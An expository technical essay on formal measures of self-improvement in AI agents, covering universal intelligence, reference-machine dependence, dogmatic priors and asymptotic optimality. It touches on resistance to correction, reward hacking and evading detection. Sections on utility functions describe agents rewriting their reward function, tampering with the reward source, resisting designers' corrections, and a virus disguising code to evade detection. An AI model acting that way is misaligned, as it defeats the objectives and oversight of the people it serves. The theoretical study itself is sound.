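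Definitions also differ on whether a program may accept a rewrite that is only as good as the alternative. Schmidhuber requires strictly higher utility, and so does *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), because there is no reason to make the effort for no improvement. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that accepts any action, including a rewrite, if it has a proof that the result is at least as good as that of a default action. Their agent could accept a rewrite that brings no improvement. This is harmless in one step, but it means that a series of accepted rewrites is not necessarily a series of improvements.

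Mahoney's definition concerns a sequence of programs. In Yampolskiy's account, a goal is a fixed function G that scores every number, and a program's output after a given running time is treated as a number. A program has the goal G if more running time would eventually raise the score of its output and would never lower it. For one program to improve on another, both must have the goal G and, among other requirements, there must be some running time after which the new program's output scores higher than the old one's. An improving sequence is an infinite list of programs in which each improves on the one before. The first program is recursively self-improving if each program in the list, when given a special input, outputs the code of the next.

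For example, if G scores a number by its size, a program that prints larger and larger numbers has the goal G, and a program that reaches large numbers sooner could improve on it. Unlike Υ, the definition rewards speed, because it compares outputs at equal running times. But it does not measure generality unless G does.

As Mahoney uses the word, "recursive" self-improvement requires each program to write its successor, but it doesn't require the gains to grow. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, some people use the term "recursive self-improvement" whenever a model's capabilities feed back into improving models, while others use it only when that feedback is strong enough.

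### Which utility function judges the change

Mahoney's goal stays fixed for the entire sequence, but a program that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite the part that defines its goal. Everitt and colleagues describe a program that plays chess through a text interface and has a utility function that rewards winning. The program discovers a bug in the interface that lets it enter a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

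Suppose a game-playing program replaces its utility function, which gives a win 1 and any other result 0, with one that gives every result 1. Its win rate then falls from 60 percent to 10 percent. Under the old function, average utility per game falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Under the new function, both versions score 1. The change looks like a gain, from 0.6 to 1, only if each version is scored by its own function, but those two scores are on different scales.

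Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. They prove that such an agent can act optimally by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. They call an agent ignorant if it judges the future by its present utility function but predicts that future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions. An ignorant agent is indifferent between a harmless rewrite and a ruinous one, since neither affects its predictions.

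A realistic agent judges a rewrite by its current utility function and takes into account what the rewritten version would do. If its initial policy is optimal by this standard, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally in the situations that actually arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* showed that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification. Everitt and colleagues consider all optimal policies, however they break ties, and find that any changes these policies make to themselves are essentially harmless.

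The theorem concerns safety and is little help in measuring improvement, because a rewrite cannot improve an initial policy that is already optimal. Its guarantee does not extend to imperfect programs. The case for judging by the old function still applies to them, since otherwise a program could reach a perfect score by adopting a function that is easier to satisfy.

Judging by the old function also has drawbacks. If the designers specified the function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, since exploration often lowers the reward it expects. "Always right" is a small example of this, because its whole mid-life advantage comes from dropping the random presses.

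Υ scores a program by the reward it receives from the environment, not by the old function or the new one. A program that stopped trying to win would score whatever reward it then collected. It therefore couldn't raise its score with the chess program's trick, but it could by tampering with the source of the reward. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover an agent that alters the chessboard program to give high reward without a win. Under Υ, a chessboard program that an agent can alter is another environment, and the reward obtained by altering it counts in full.

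### Agents inside their environment

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment affects an agent only through observations and rewards, so it cannot damage the agent's memory, edit its code or switch it off. Orseau and Ring propose a measure without this separation between agent and environment. They first store the program's code and memory in the environment. At each step the current code proposes a successor, but the environment determines what the successor actually is, so the proposal may go through intact, damaged or not at all. They then let the environment carry out the program's computations too. Speed now matters even without an added time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the program gets done.

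Their final formula contains no separate actions and observations, only the successive states of the program, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], with one term for every possible next state πₜ.

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces the next state, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight given to utility at time t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to a chosen length.

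In one of their examples, the environment is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent is a pattern of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a critical part, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can drift in and destroy the heart. The best initial pattern is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest.

This measure compares only initial programs. An initial program's value already includes everything that happens to it later, including its own rewrites, so the measure has a new form of the difficulty with Υ. Fallenstein and Soares adapt the idea to the choice between versions. An agent choosing its next version can treat each candidate, including its unchanged code, as an ordinary part of the environment and consider what would follow from running it. The agent then compares versions partway through its life, in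 surroundings that can interfere with either one.

Treating a program's code as part of the environment can change whether a rewrite counts as an improvement, even if the program acts as before. For example, a computer virus does not raise its Υ score by disguising its code to evade detection software. But the disguise is an improvement if utility depends on survival and the environment includes detection software that can read the code.

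Environments that can read an agent's code also create a problem for the strongest claim about a rewrite, that it does at least as well as the old version in every environment. Orseau and Ring observe that for every agent, some environment gives that agent no reward and every other agent full reward. If such environments count, any new version does worse than the old one in at least one environment, so whether it is an improvement depends on how the environments are weighted.

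An embedded measure also requires more input from its user. Υ gets its weights from K and its goals from the environments' rewards, but Orseau and Ring's formula needs a utility function and a ρ that describes the world. They acknowledge that we have very little insight into ρ. It may even be unclear what counts as the new version, since the boundary between program and environment can blur as soon as they interact. Yampolskiy raises a similar question about what "self" refers to when a program has replaced most of its code. Comparing initial programs avoids the question.

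Someone outside the system could in principle calculate each initial program's value and choose the program with the highest. Judging its own successors is harder for an agent, because it must reason about programs as powerful as itself. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that makes a rewrite only after proving it acceptable, and whose successor would follow the same rule in the same proof system. To trust the successor, the agent would have to prove that whatever the system proves is true. Theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb imply that no consistent system of this strength can prove that about itself. The agent therefore cannot approve some obviously safe rewrites, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

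Assuming that the successor is trustworthy doesn't work either. For example, an agent's only goal might be that someone eventually presses a certain button. It reasons that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will. Each later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

One partial solution gives each version a slightly weaker proof system than the version before it. An agent that starts seven levels up can then justify only seven rewrites. Another partial solution allows an unlimited series of rewrites, but only for statements of a restricted form, such as a claim that a certain disaster does not happen at any time step.

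A further complication is that an environment may contain other copies of the program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes ideal agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Such an agent starts with a universal prior over entire universes, itself included, and treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, it can expect the copy to choose as it does, so it has a reason to cooperate, whereas standard game theory recommends defection.

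Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A program that always defects is playing against a copy of itself, and it rewrites itself to cooperate. If the copy makes the same change, each player's payoff rises from 1 to 3. But a comparison of the kind used in Υ keeps the other player the same and changes only the program's version. The new version then does worse than the old one in both cases, getting 0 instead of 1 against a defector and 3 instead of 5 against a cooperator.

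## How can a change of reference machine reverse a ranking?

The comparisons so far took the environments' weights as given, but those weights depend on the reference machine. If c is the invariance theorem's constant for two machines, switching from one to the other can multiply or divide an environment's weight by up to 2^c. This factor is 8 when c is 3 bits and 1,024 when c is 10 bits.

### Where the constant does no harm

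A few hundred bits make little difference to the complexity of a long text, and changing the reference machine has similarly little effect on prediction over a long sequence. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider a predictor that uses a universal prior to guess the next bit of a computable sequence. The number of wrong guesses is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a different machine changes this limit only by a constant, such as a few hundred extra errors over a billion guesses.

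*Realism about the external world* (2026) gives a related reason why theorists usually treat the choice of machine as insignificant. The probabilities that two universal machines assign to the same string stay within constant factors of each other, however long the string is. With two slightly different coins, the ratio between the probabilities can grow without limit as the sequence of flips gets longer. For example, a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time is about 400 million times as likely as a fair coin to produce 1,000 heads in a row.

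Universal intelligence has a similar guarantee, since an agent's scores on two machines differ by a factor of at most 2^c. But Υ never exceeds 1, so it cannot keep growing until the constant becomes negligible. With c = 3, an agent that scores 0.1 on one machine could score anything from 0.0125 to 0.8 on the other. If two agents' ranges overlap, the guarantee doesn't determine which one ranks higher on the other machine.

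### Three bits are enough

Suppose a program rewrites itself and then does worse in environment 1, better in environment 2, and equally well everywhere else. The table leaves out the other environments because they add the same amount to both versions' scores. On the first machine, environments 1 and 2 have complexities of 2 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On the second machine, the complexities are swapped.

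| Version | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Score with K = 2 and 5 | Score with K = 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| New | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.153 | 0.241 |

The rewrite is a deterioration on the first machine and an improvement on the second, although both versions behave exactly the same on each.

Machines like these exist. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen show how to build a machine that assigns any two different complexities to an environment and its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. Their method also works for environments 1 and 2. On the first machine, the program 01 computes environment 1, the program 00001 computes environment 2, and every program of some ordinary machine runs when prefixed with 0000001. The second machine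 is the same except that the two short programs are swapped. The complexities of environments 1 and 2 then change by three bits each, and no other environment's complexity changes, so c is 3.

These machines are contrived, and they give environments 1 and 2 far more weight than all the others together, but the reversal doesn't depend on that. If the complexities were 102 and 105 bits on one machine and 105 and 102 on the other, every score in the table would be smaller by a factor of 2^100, but the old version would still lead on the first machine and the new one on the second.

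The length of a program can easily differ by a few bits between practical programming languages, because one language may have a built-in command for something that another has to spell out. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* compares a reference machine that resembles Lisp, a language built around lists, with one that resembles Prolog, a language built around logical rules. On the Lisp-like machine, environments that lists describe compactly have more weight, so improving an agent's performance in those would raise its score fastest. On the Prolog-like machine, environments with a logical rule structure have more weight. A program that chose its own rewrites by their effect on Υ could therefore develop in different directions on the two machines.

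### When a verdict is safe

Let G be the new version's weighted gains, added up over all environments where it does better than the old one, and let L be its weighted losses. The rewrite counts as an improvement if G is greater than L. At worst, a change of machine divides every weight in G by 2^c and multiplies every weight in L by 2^c. The new version is still ahead after the change if

G / 2^c > L × 2^c, or equivalently G / L > 2^(2c).

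For a verdict in favour of the old version, G and L change places.

In the example, the old version leads on the first machine. Its advantage in environment 1 is 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1, and its disadvantage in environment 2 is 0.7 × 1/32, or about 0.022. The ratio of advantage to disadvantage is about 4.6, but with c = 3 it would have to be above 64 to rule out a reversal. On the second machine the new version leads with a ratio of 14, which is also too low. The change of machine lowers the old version's ratio from about 4.6 to 1/14, a factor of exactly 64. The worst case can therefore occur, so no smaller threshold would be safe in general.

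Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, arrive at the same factor, written 4^c, for a predictor trained on environments weighted by one machine and tested on environments weighted by another. Their bound on the predictor's average extra error grows in proportion to c + 4^c × η, where η measures how far the trained predictor falls short of the ideal one. They note that the constants may be large. Better training can offset the factor by reducing η, but nothing similar can be reduced when comparing two given versions of a program, because their gains and losses are already fixed.

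The condition becomes very demanding as c grows. For machines that differ by up to 10 bits, the gains must exceed the losses by a factor of more than a million. For 100 bits the factor is about 10^60, and Kolmogorov expected even reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits. A verdict that fails the test may still hold on the other machine, but the size of c can't guarantee it.

A rewrite with no losses would pass for every c, but Leike and Hutter proved that if one policy does better than another in some computable environment, it does worse in a different one. L is therefore never zero for a rewrite that brings any gain, though L may be extremely small.

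### A machine for any environment

In the example, the two machines disagreed about a pair of environments. Hibbard proved that a machine can make a single environment decide everything. For any environment μ and any positive number ε, however small, there is a universal machine on which every agent π satisfies

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

Hibbard's proof constructs the machine. Start with any universal machine U of the kind that Υ requires, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. Choose a whole number n large enough that 2^(−n) is less than ε. The new machine reads its program as follows:

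- If the program is the single bit 1, the machine computes μ.
- If the program starts with at least one and at most n zeros followed by a 1, the machine runs forever without producing anything.
- If the program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine passes everything after those zeros to U and does what U would do.

The new machine is universal because it can run every program for U behind a fixed label. The shortest program for μ is now one bit long, so μ has a weight of 1/2. The shortest program for every other environment is n + 1 bits longer than it was on U, so the environment's weight is smaller by a factor of 2^(n+1). These weights added up to at most 1 on U, so on the new machine they add up to at most 2^(−n−1), which is less than ε. No value exceeds 1, so the other environments together contribute less than ε to any agent's score. The rest of the score is half the agent's value in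 μ, which completes the proof.

The factor of one half makes no difference to rankings. If the new version of a program beats the old one by 0.1 in μ, it will score higher on any such machine with ε = 0.05 or less, however the two compare in other environments. Now suppose a rewrite raises a program's score on someone's preferred machine. By Leike and Hutter's theorem, the new version does worse than the old one in at least one environment. Building Hibbard's machine around that environment, with a small enough ε, reverses the ranking. So no rewrite raises a program's score on every universal machine.

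The invariance theorem still holds for all these machines, because c can depend on the pair of machines being compared. If the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long on U and one bit long on a machine with chess built in, c must be at least 999 for that pair.

On the chess machine, a rewrite that turned a hopeless chess player into a perfect one would add about 0.5 to Υ, instead of almost nothing. Suppose n = 10 and the rewrite also destroys everything else the program could do. That loss lowers Υ by at most 2^(−11), or about 0.0005. A gain of 0.001 in the program's value at chess would offset it, and with any larger gain the rewrite would count as an improvement in universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter reckon that Deep Blue scores very low, but on this machine it would be among the highest-scoring agents.

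Hibbard also applies the construction to AIXI, using the environment that gives it no reward in the first n steps. If most of the reward is available in those steps, the agent that this environment favours can score higher than AIXI. This is possible only because AIXI was built on a different machine from the one now used to measure it.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) suggests that the dependence on the machine could be considered a feature, since there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program. That is a legitimate use of the formula, but it brings back the choice of weights that universal intelligence was supposed to settle. The weights are also much harder to read from a reference machine than from a table that lists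 arithmetic at 75 percent and chess at 25 percent, and a claim that Υ has risen means little unless we know which machine was used.

### How much Legg and Hutter conceded

Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem in 2007. They based their weights on computation because it doesn't depend on any particular culture or species, but wrote that they had "not entirely removed the problem" of bias. They thought the limit on how much each weight can change gives some protection, but the relative intelligence of agents can still change with the reference machine. One remedy they mention is to limit the machine's complexity, for example by restricting its number of internal states and tape symbols. For highly intelligent machines that cope with a wide range of environments, they expected a change from one simple reference machine to another to have only a minor effect. They also thought their ranking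 of simple agents, from random play upwards, was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

They gave no proof, but a reasonable argument supports the expectation. Suppose a rewrite gains 0.1 in each of 1,000 environments and loses 0.1 in each of 500 others, all with the same weight, so the total gains are twice the total losses. Suppose also that a second machine makes each environment three bits simpler or three bits more complex, with a coin flip deciding which. The guarantee would require a ratio of gains to losses above 64, but the ratio on the second machine will usually stay within about 10 percent of 2, because the changes in weight affect gains and losses in much the same way.

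The argument is weakest where it treats the changes in weight as independent coin flips. A language with built-in lists shortens the programs for many list-based environments at once. If a rewrite gains mostly in those environments and loses mostly in logic puzzles, the weights within each group change together, and the 1,500 environments behave much like the two in the table. Legg and Hutter's expectation is therefore more plausible for a rewrite that helps with many unrelated kinds of environment than for one that trades one kind of skill for another, which is the kind that most needs a yardstick.

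Considering only simple machines excludes any machine with a complicated environment built in, but it does not make c negligible for simple environments. Alexander estimates that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits determine almost all of an agent's score. That cutoff may be too low, since the combined weight of more complex environments shrinks slowly. But if c is 100 or more, the invariance theorem does not protect whatever part of the score the environments of at most 100 bits determine, because it allows them to appear in any order of complexity.

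There is little empirical evidence on how stable rankings are when the reference machine changes. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* tested several learning agents and found that their ranking stayed the same under minor changes to one simple reference machine, but it calls this result only one data point. It also predicts that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score high on any machine, provided they can first train on sample environments.

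Even if two versions of a program score high on every reference machine, which one ranks higher can depend on the machine. Successive versions of a capable program may have nearly equal scores, such as 0.60 for the old one and 0.61 for the new one. If another machine gives the old version 0.61 and the new one 0.60, each score has changed only slightly, as Legg and Hutter expected, but a change that counted as an improvement on the first machine counts as a deterioration on the second.

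## Can any program be made to score near the top or the bottom?

Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of weights can change scores drastically, not just reorder versions with nearly equal scores. Under some universal mixtures, a program that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can, and under others, an AIXI built for a different mixture scores almost zero.

Their version of Υ differs slightly from the original. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total has no cap, and the reward at step t is multiplied by a discount weight γₜ, where the weights have a finite sum. Γₖ is the sum of the weights from step k onwards, so Γₖ/Γ₁ is those steps' share of the total weight. With a discount factor of 0.95, this share is 0.95^(k−1), which is about 60 percent at step 11 and 1 percent at step 91. An agent's value is its expected discounted reward divided by Γ₁, so it still lies between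 0 and 1.

Leike and Hutter also allow any universal prior, not just 2^(−K). The prior must give every environment a positive weight, the weights must add up to at most 1, and a program must be able to approximate them from below. Leike and Hutter also admit environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The universal mixture, written ξ, is one of these, so it counts as an environment.

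### Adding weight to one environment

Most of the results depend on a short lemma. If ξ is a universal mixture and ρ is any environment, then qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture, provided that q is positive and q + q′ is at most 1. This is because every environment keeps q times its old weight, which is still positive, and ρ gets an additional q′.

A prior qualifies as universal if a program can approximate it and it gives no environment a weight of zero. These conditions exclude very little. If ξ is a universal mixture and ρ is one of its environments, then 0.001ξ + 0.999ρ is also a universal mixture, even though ρ has at least 99.9 percent of the weight. Similarly, Hibbard's machine with a one-bit program for chess gives chess half the weight.

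### The dogmatic prior

Choose any computable policy π, such as never pressing a button. Now define an environment ν as follows. As long as every action so far is the one π would have taken, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities of ξ. After the first action that departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this permanent zero "hell". Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the two parts these weights:

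ξ′ = (1 − ε)ν + εξ.

By the lemma, ξ′ is a universal mixture.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and AIXI is built on ξ′. It initially assigns probability 0.99 to any departure from π leading to hell. If it has followed π so far and continues to, its expected reward is the same under ν as under ξ. If it departs from π, it gets nothing with probability 0.99 and a value of at most 1 with probability 0.01, so its expected value is at most 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π as long as π's expected value is above 0.01. The theorem holds for every computable deterministic π and every positive ε.

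More experience doesn't help. Bayes' rule shifts weight between two hypotheses only when they assign different probabilities to what the agent has seen. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every observation and reward, so after a million steps the odds are still 99 to 1. Departing from π could distinguish them, but the agent considers that too dangerous.

In *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion of the result on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter imagines an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid". Steady punishment would eventually make it stop, because once it expects less than ε reward from printing the sentence, it has little to lose by stopping. But if ε is small enough, an occasional stray reward may be enough to keep it printing.

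The loss can be large even in simple tasks. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3, and a dogmatic prior for that policy keeps AIXI at the same average, although random guessing would earn 1/2. AIXI avoids this loss if it cares only about the next reward, because the threat of hell then doesn't affect its choices.

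Another commenter correctly objected that the agent is doing the right thing, given its prior. This AIXI is optimal when scored on its own mixture and looks stupid only when scored on a different one.

### A machine on which every program ties

The indifference prior gives every agent the same score. Suppose that only the first m rewards count and that there are two actions, left and right. The prior comes from a new reference machine, built from any existing one, that reads the first m bits of each program as instructions for swapping actions. If the third bit is 1, for example, the new machine switches the agent's third action to the other one. It then runs the rest of the program on the old machine with the altered actions.

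Because every list of m swaps has the same weight, the old machine receives actions distributed like coin flips, whatever the agent does. All policies therefore get the same score, and no rewrite can change it.

This works only for a fixed lifetime. If rewards after step m also count, the theorem no longer applies to the same machine. The machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, so Leike and Hutter call it unnatural.

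Leike adds a machine that makes AIXItl fail. AIXItl is a computable approximation of AIXI that runs only policies for which it has formally proved a minimum value. The machine also searches for a contradiction in AIXItl's proof system, and it would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If the system is consistent, the machine never finds one and behaves exactly like an ordinary machine. But the system can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove a minimum value for any policy, and AIXItl has no policy it can run.

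### Both ends of the scale

As with the original Υ, no agent can score exactly 1. None can score exactly 0 either, because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does. The lowest attainable score belongs to an agent that minimises reward as expertly as AIXI maximises it. Replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns minimising reward into maximising it, so getting close to the bottom of the scale takes as much skill as getting close to the top.

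No computable program reaches the highest or lowest score, but Leike and Hutter prove that computable programs can come as close as one likes to either. If two policies choose the same actions for the first k steps, their values differ by at most Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁ in every environment, because only later rewards can differ. A program can therefore score close to AIXI by storing AIXI's action after every possible history of the first k steps in a look-up table, whatever it does afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a table for 90 steps brings the score within 0.01 of AIXI's. The same argument works for any other policy, including the one with the lowest score.

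The theorem shows only that such a table exists. Even if each step had only two possible combinations of observation and reward, the table would need about 10^27 entries. Nobody has a general procedure for calculating the entries, because AIXI is uncomputable.

Some computable program scores close to the minimum on ξ, and an AIXI built on a dogmatic prior for that program can be made to score close to it too. The program's expected value on ξ is positive after every history of k steps, and there are only finitely many such histories, so some positive ε is smaller than all these values. With that ε, AIXI copies the program for the first k steps, which brings its own score on ξ close to the minimum.

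One can also keep AIXI as it is and change the measure. For a given AIXI, we can define an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is the one AIXI takes, and reward 1 forever if it is any other. The new measure gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε and ξ a weight of ε. Under this measure, AIXI scores at most ε, while every program that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε.

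Leike and Hutter prove that any computable program, even one that does nothing, has almost the highest possible score on some universal mixture. A dogmatic prior for doing nothing has this effect because it limits what other policies can score, while leaving the idle program's score unchanged. If the program scores 0.2 on ξ, it also scores 0.2 on ξ′, since idleness brings the same rewards under ν as under ξ. Any other policy loses nearly all further reward once it acts. With ε = 0.01, no agent can score above 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.208 on ξ′.

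The idle program scores close to 1 if nearly all the weight is on an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever when the first action is to do nothing, and 0 forever otherwise. If that environment has a weight of 1 − ε, the idle program scores at least 1 − ε, and so does every other program that does nothing at the first step. Leike and Hutter put 99.9 percent of the weight on an environment of this kind to show that the scale can have a gap, since no deterministic policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999 on their mixture. A rewrite that leaves the first action unchanged can't move the score there by more than 0.001, however much it improves the program otherwise.

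### No version is at least as good everywhere

All these mixtures were tailored to particular programs. Pareto optimality avoids this problem because it needs no weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one. However, every policy meets this criterion because, as Leike and Hutter proved, a gain in one computable environment always comes with a loss in another. Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't set AIXI apart from other agents.

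Suppose, for contradiction, that a new version of a program does at least as well as the old one in every computable environment and better in at least one. The two versions can't behave identically, so they choose different actions after some history that is possible for both. Take the shortest such history after which their values still differ in the environment that favours the new version, and let k be the step at which the actions differ.

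We can define an environment that repeats the observations and rewards of that history for the first k − 1 steps. If the agent takes the old version's action at step k, the environment gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. If the agent takes any other action, the environment gives 0 from step k on.

Both versions collect the same rewards before step k. From step k on, the old version collects all the remaining reward and the new one collects none, so the old version's value is higher by Γₖ/Γ₁. This contradicts the assumption that the new version never does worse. The environment is computable even if the old version is not, because a program for it only has to store a finite history and a single action.

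Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because each one favours a particular policy. They have finitely many states, so excluding more complicated environments doesn't change the result. Leike extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random. If, after the shared history, the old version takes an action with probability 0.6 and the new version takes it with probability 0.5, an environment that rewards this action still favours the old version, though by less.

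So no rewrite, even one that looks like a clear improvement, can do at least as well as the original program in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose the original always presses the left button, and the rewrite tries both buttons and then keeps to the better one. The rewrite does worse in an environment where the first press of the right button ends all reward.

### Ranking two versions in either order

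A stronger statement about rankings follows from the same proof and the mixing lemma. Let A and B be two deterministic versions whose actions first differ at step k, with reward still to come, so that Γₖ is positive. Let μ be the environment that repeats their shared history and then gives 1 forever after A's action and 0 forever after any other. A's value in μ exceeds B's by Γₖ/Γ₁. Now score both versions on the universal mixture (1 − ε)μ + εξ, where ξ can be any universal mixture:

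Υ(A) − Υ(B) = (1 − ε) × Γₖ/Γ₁ + ε × [Υ_ξ(A) − Υ_ξ(B)] ≥ (1 − ε) × Γₖ/Γ₁ − ε.

The inequality holds because two scores on ξ can't differ by more than 1. If ε is small enough, the right-hand side is positive and A ranks higher. Replacing μ with an environment that rewards B's action puts B ahead by at least the same margin.

With a discount factor of 0.95 and ε = 0.01, two versions of a program that first differ at step 10 can be made to score at least 0.61 apart, with either version ahead. If they first differ at step 100, Γₖ/Γ₁ is only about 0.006, so ε has to be smaller. An ε of 0.001 gives a margin of at least 0.005.

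The argument doesn't depend on discounting. Under Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, the environment can give all the reward remaining after the shared history at step k. The argument also holds however capable the versions are, even if one is a superb learner and the other repeats a single action. Two versions compare the same way on every universal mixture only if they never act differently while reward remains, in which case they tie.

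Reversing a close ranking takes much less weight on one odd environment than the 99 percent that an ε of 0.01 gives it. Suppose B leads A by 0.01 on someone's preferred mixture ξ, and the two first differ at step 10. Give the odd environment μ a weight of q and ξ the remaining 1 − q. A moves ahead once 0.63q exceeds 0.01 × (1 − q), which happens when q is about 1.6 percent. Under the weighting 2^(−K), an environment has that much weight if its shortest program is six bits long. A sensible reference machine seems unlikely to have such a short program for μ, but universality does not rule it out.

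### What the agent still learns

Bad weights in the prior harm prediction less than they harm action, because a predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Only part of the convergence guarantee for prediction therefore applies to AIXI. Under any universal prior, its estimate of the reward it will get by following its own policy converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it never takes need not improve.

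An AIXI agent that always presses left because of a dogmatic prior will eventually forecast the rewards from pressing left almost perfectly, but its forecasts for pressing right may stay wrong forever. A program that used such forecasts to choose its rewrites could likewise end up with accurate estimates for its current version and poor ones for the alternatives.

In some restricted classes of environments, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, a Bayesian agent's value does converge to the optimum, provided that its mixture contains only such environments and its planning horizon keeps growing. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action, and no mistake cuts the agent off from the rest of the environment.

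### Optimal in the long run

Leike considers eight definitions of an optimal agent and finds that only one, asymptotic optimality, is objective, attainable and not trivial. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, the gap between its value from now on and the best value still attainable shrinks to zero over time. The definition doesn't weight environments, so the choice of reference machine doesn't affect it.

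AIXI doesn't meet this standard. Orseau proved that a Bayesian agent eventually settles on its current strategy because further exploration no longer seems worthwhile. If an action it has stopped trying later becomes the better one, the agent never detects the change. In the environment Orseau constructed, the agent's value stays permanently 1/2 below the optimum.

Agents that explore more can meet the standard. Thompson sampling draws an environment at random according to the agent's current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that its expected gap shrinks to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq whose gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 if it plans only a bounded number of steps ahead. This is a stricter property than shrinking to zero in expectation.

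Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, add AIQI, an agent that doesn't model its environment. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. For any margin, however small, they can set AIQI's parameters so that its gap eventually stays within that margin. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the true pattern of its own future rewards. The random actions matter because no deterministic policy can achieve this for margins below 1/4.

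Asymptotic optimality has serious drawbacks as a yardstick for rewrites. It ignores performance over any finite period, so a version that wastes its first million steps can qualify as easily as one that learns in ten. It is also pass/fail, and every real program fails its strict form, since *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* reports that no computable policy has the property in all computable environments.

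The long-run standard can also conflict with Υ. One of Leike's examples amounts to a row of slot machines. The first always pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose the first machine pays 0.99, there are 100 others, and the game lasts 100 rounds. An agent that always plays the first machine collects 99. Thompson sampling tries the others until it finds the one that pays 1, which takes about 50 rounds on average, so it collects about 50. A program that rewrote itself from the first strategy to Thompson sampling would gain a long-run guarantee but lose about half its reward over those 100 rounds.

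The guarantee covers only what an agent can still achieve, so an agent that can no longer earn any reward satisfies it automatically. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* gives the example of an agent that destroys itself at the first step and gets no reward afterwards. No later action could improve on that, so the agent counts as asymptotically optimal.

Pursuing asymptotic optimality also drives agents towards such positions. A trap is a state with very low reward and no way out, and *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that an agent can't be asymptotically optimal unless it explores boldly enough to fall into traps eventually. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) says that asymptotic optimality "dooms an agent". The agent has to explore this way because any unexplored part of its environment might hold a large reward,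 and it can't tell which parts are traps without trying them.

Leike obtains a better guarantee by considering only environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Under mild conditions on the discounting, an agent whose expected gap shrinks to zero in these environments will earn as much reward per step as the best policy in the long run. A program that can ruin its own code with a bad rewrite may not be able to recover, so the result probably does not apply to self-modification.

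### A relative theory

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of reference machine. They call Legg and Hutter's measure "entirely subjective". Hutter had earlier written that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, and Leike says the results seriously challenge that expectation.

"Entirely subjective" fairly describes a comparison that has to hold on every universal mixture. But once someone fixes a mixture, Υ gives each program one definite score, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) claims for AIXI only the highest expected reward under the prior AIXI was built on.

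On LessWrong, one commenter proposed repairing bad priors with a learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent and makes it try many actions. After a long enough phase, agents with different universal priors should agree. Another commenter asked how the operator would know when to stop. The agent's prior might give a large weight to a world exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun, and no safe training exercise could rule that out.

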